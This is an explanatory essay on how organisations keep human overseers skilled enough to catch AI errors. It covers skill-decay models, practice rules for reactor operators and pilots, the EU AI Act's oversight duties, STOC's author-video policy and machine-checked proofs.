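A company could decide to keep enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any failure. With the two less accurate checkers, this would add no cost, because the cheapest plan already achieves it. Only with the strong checker would it raise the company's total costs, including the harm from missed errors, by about 15 percent.

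Companies that bear only part of the harm have even less reason to keep one. With the intermediate checker, a company that bears 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 percent. Hospitals may be in this position, since patients bear most of the harm from a missed infection. Making hospitals liable would correct that incentive, but it may not be enough, because the company in the table that catches 21.5 percent of errors already pays for all the harm it causes.

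### How much skill to hold in reserve

Employers often plan to retrain people if the need arises. Gan and Gan show what this leaves uncovered with a simple calculation, which assumes that staff lose 10 percent of their skill per period (the table above assumes 15 percent). Suppose the staff need a skill of 1 to do the job, and new training first helps four periods after the checker fails. If they start at exactly 1, their skill in those four periods is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so they are good enough only in the first. To have a skill of 1 in the fourth period, they must start with

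1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

They therefore need a reserve of about 37 percent. At a loss of 15 percent per period, the starting level would be 1 / 0.85³ = 1.63. At the 10 percent rate, a team that starts with just enough skill to catch half of errors would catch about 41 percent by the fourth period.

The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already on their way, or if checking by hand during the failure restores skill. A company can also get through a failure by postponing decisions, bringing in outside experts, or telling its staff to object on weaker evidence. If staff object to 20 percent of correct work instead of 5 percent, the company with the strong checker catches 50.6 percent of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5 percent. A hospital can't postpone treating sepsis, but it could order more blood tests while its software is down.

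How long failures last matters as well as how often they happen. In one version of the illustration, the checker is down a fifth of the time. If failures come at random, a first unit of skill is worth the same whether the checker is up or down, but if they tend to persist, it is worth more than twice as much during a failure as before one. A company that expects rare but long failures therefore has the strongest reason to invest in skill only once a failure has begun, which is too late to help with the first decisions.

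### What the result depends on

Gan and Gan chose the numbers in their illustration and did not measure them in any workplace. A period could be a week or a year. The direction of the result depends mainly on whether skill and the checker are substitutes, which they write as

∂²m / ∂K∂G > 0

where m is the chance of missing an error while the checker works. It means that extra skill prevents fewer misses when the checker is better. In their model this always holds if staff object to more than about 2.3 percent of correct work. Under a stricter limit it still holds if the checker, with only untrained people to help, catches at least half of the errors. It could fail for a tool that makes expertise more useful, such as a scanner whose sharper images show details that only a radiologist can interpret.

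Several other assumptions make conditions in the model more favorable than in a real workplace. It assumes that the company notices at once when its checker fails, and that errors are no more common during failures, although an update that breaks the checker might also introduce new mistakes. It also assumes that staff use the checker's evidence fully, without automation bias, and that their own evidence is independent of the checker's. On the other hand, if training can maintain skill cheaply, or skill barely fades in a particular job, much of the problem disappears. Gan and Gan cite the Polish colonoscopy study and research on pilots, but they acknowledge that none of this evidence isolates their mechanism.

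Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, start from a different assumption. In the simplest version of their model, a firm has an AI that does the work better than its employee, who matters only when the AI fails. Having the employee take part in the work lowers output today but maintains the skill for later. To keep that skill constant, the share of the work that must go through the employee is

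h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast the employee forgets and φ is how fast they learn. Take γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, as in one of their examples. If the AI fails 45 percent of the time, the employee has to take part in 57 percent of the work. If it fails 10 percent of the time, the figure is 86 percent, because failures themselves provide practice. A more reliable AI thus makes skill more expensive to keep just as the firm needs it less often.

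The two models predict different investments in skill when a firm's AI does better work but fails as often as before. In Singh and colleagues' model, the investment doesn't change, because what the employee can do during a failure is worth as much as ever. In Gan and Gan's model, the firm invests less, because staff also help find errors on ordinary days, and that help is worth less when the AI does better work. Singh and colleagues' assumption suits the remote specialists whom a driverless Waymo car contacts when it meets an ambiguous road, while Gan and Gan's is closer to the radiation oncology staff who adjust an AI's plans every day.

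Singh and colleagues also ask which employees get the practice. A firm whose staff can't leave gives most of it to the least skilled, who cost the least to bring up to an adequate level. It gives none to the most skilled, and lets their ability decline as long as they remain good enough to step in. If people can change employers and care strongly about staying skilled, firms must compete by offering work that builds skill, and the benefit shifts towards more skilled workers. The fifth premise could then fail without any regulation. But if people care only a little, the firm invests even less than it would if they couldn't leave, because those who do leave take their skill with them.

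### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

Regulators can require practice that employers wouldn't otherwise pay for. eCFR's *Licenses*, part of the online code of US federal regulations, sets a minimum amount of practice for people who operate nuclear power reactors. To stay active, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before working independently again. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise handling emergencies, in a simulator if necessary. They practise responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power every year, and to a malfunction of an automatic control system every two years.

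Shifts alone might not maintain operators' skills, because an operator can spend a quiet shift watching the automation, which Bainbridge thought gives people little practice. The tests and simulated emergencies make operators work out what is wrong and act on it. A hospital that wanted a similar rule would need to have its nurses judge simulated patients without alerts, rather than only count their hours on the ward.

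The rule for airline pilots is narrower. According to eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and may do them in an approved simulator. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* adds that pilots who miss this requirement must requalify under an examiner, with exercises that include an engine failure during takeoff. This maintains the skill of landing, but other skills can still fade. The pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation than with handling the aircraft.

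In January 2013 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also tried encouragement, urging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its advice had changed anything. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time. PBS reported that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged manual flying under normal conditions.

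The audit's findings on monitoring are even more relevant to AI. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned how pilots should monitor the aircraft and each other. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess monitoring beyond listening to what pilots called out. A training rule that airlines had to follow from 2019 added monitoring to simulator sessions but did not require airlines to grade pilots on it. Regulators may find it much harder to test whether someone is paying attention than to count landings.

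Gan and Gan suggest combining the parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by how many errors people need to catch, not by hours worked. Such tests need many cases. Even with 100 cases that contain an error and 100 that don't, the estimate of d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to distinguish a team that catches half of the errors from one that catches 90 percent, but not to detect a decline over a single period. Few nurses could judge 200 simulated patients every few months, so a hospital would probably have to combine results from a whole ward.

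### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has no such minimum. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

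The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Hallsworth's complaint that the Act doesn't address overseers' skill is therefore too strong, although he is right that these articles don't mention motivation. A nurse who needs a physician's permission to depart from an alert, as Melissa Beebe said she did, may not have the authority the article requires.

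Neither article explains how people are to stay competent once the AI does the routine work, sets a minimum amount of practice, or requires a test without the AI. A hospital might appoint an experienced nurse as overseer and still rely on the same training certificate ten years later. A regulator could argue that she was no longer competent, but the hospital would have no standard to measure her against. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume this is enough.

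*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on developers, because a system's design and the setting where people use it both contribute to automation bias. It also points out that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. Awareness may not help much anyway, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs a sepsis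 program in 2027 might therefore never have to meet these duties for it.

The same regulation relaxed organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. But the regulation also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. These could explain what continuing competence means, for example by recommending regular tests without the AI.

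### Authors who must explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has another way to test whether people understand work that an AI may have done. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026.

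The video gives at least one author a reason to learn what the paper says. But it is a much weaker test than the one reactor operators take, because authors can rehearse and choose what to talk about. Someone can also explain an argument fluently without being able to find its mistakes. The rule is more useful for keeping people involved in their own research than for catching errors.

### Proofs that a computer checks

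In mathematics, a computer can now do much of the checking. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

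Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, but nobody had to, because a small program at the core of Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks the last step as strictly as the first. People still need to make sure that this program is sound and that the statement it has checked really is the Riemann hypothesis. The statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof, and checking them takes some mathematical knowledge but not the feel for a suspicious argument that number theorists develop over years of reading proofs.

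This is the clearest case where the fifth premise fails. If mathematicians who rely on AI got worse at spotting gaps in a proof, Lean would still catch the gaps. The mathematicians might understand less of their own subject, which is the problem the STOC committee describes, but false theorems wouldn't get through as a result.

Such checks work only for claims that can be stated exactly and derived by rules. Much of mathematics and theoretical computer science qualifies, and so do some properties of software, such as never reading memory that belongs to another program. But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A program can be provably free of memory errors and still delete the wrong customer's files, so developers need enough judgment to decide what to prove.

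Most experts who oversee AI have nothing comparable. A hospital could prove that its software applies the sepsis rule correctly, but not that a particular patient has an infection. A blood test provides some of the missing evidence, but it takes time and means another needle stick for the patient. A child-welfare worker who decides that a family needs no investigation may not learn for months whether that was right. A lawyer can't prove that a contract contains every clause the client will need.

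Research by AI systems has the same problem wherever it depends on experiments. Gan and Gan mention errors, such as using test data in training or choosing the wrong statistical test, that may look plausible until someone with the right expertise examines them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that someone has to establish how reliable human review is, because otherwise a person's approval can make an unproven result look verified. A laboratory could test its reviewers with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for other overseers. If AI systems also check the research, the laboratory would need to repeat the test as they get better at it, because Gan and Gan's model predicts that it will then spend less on keeping its reviewers skilled.
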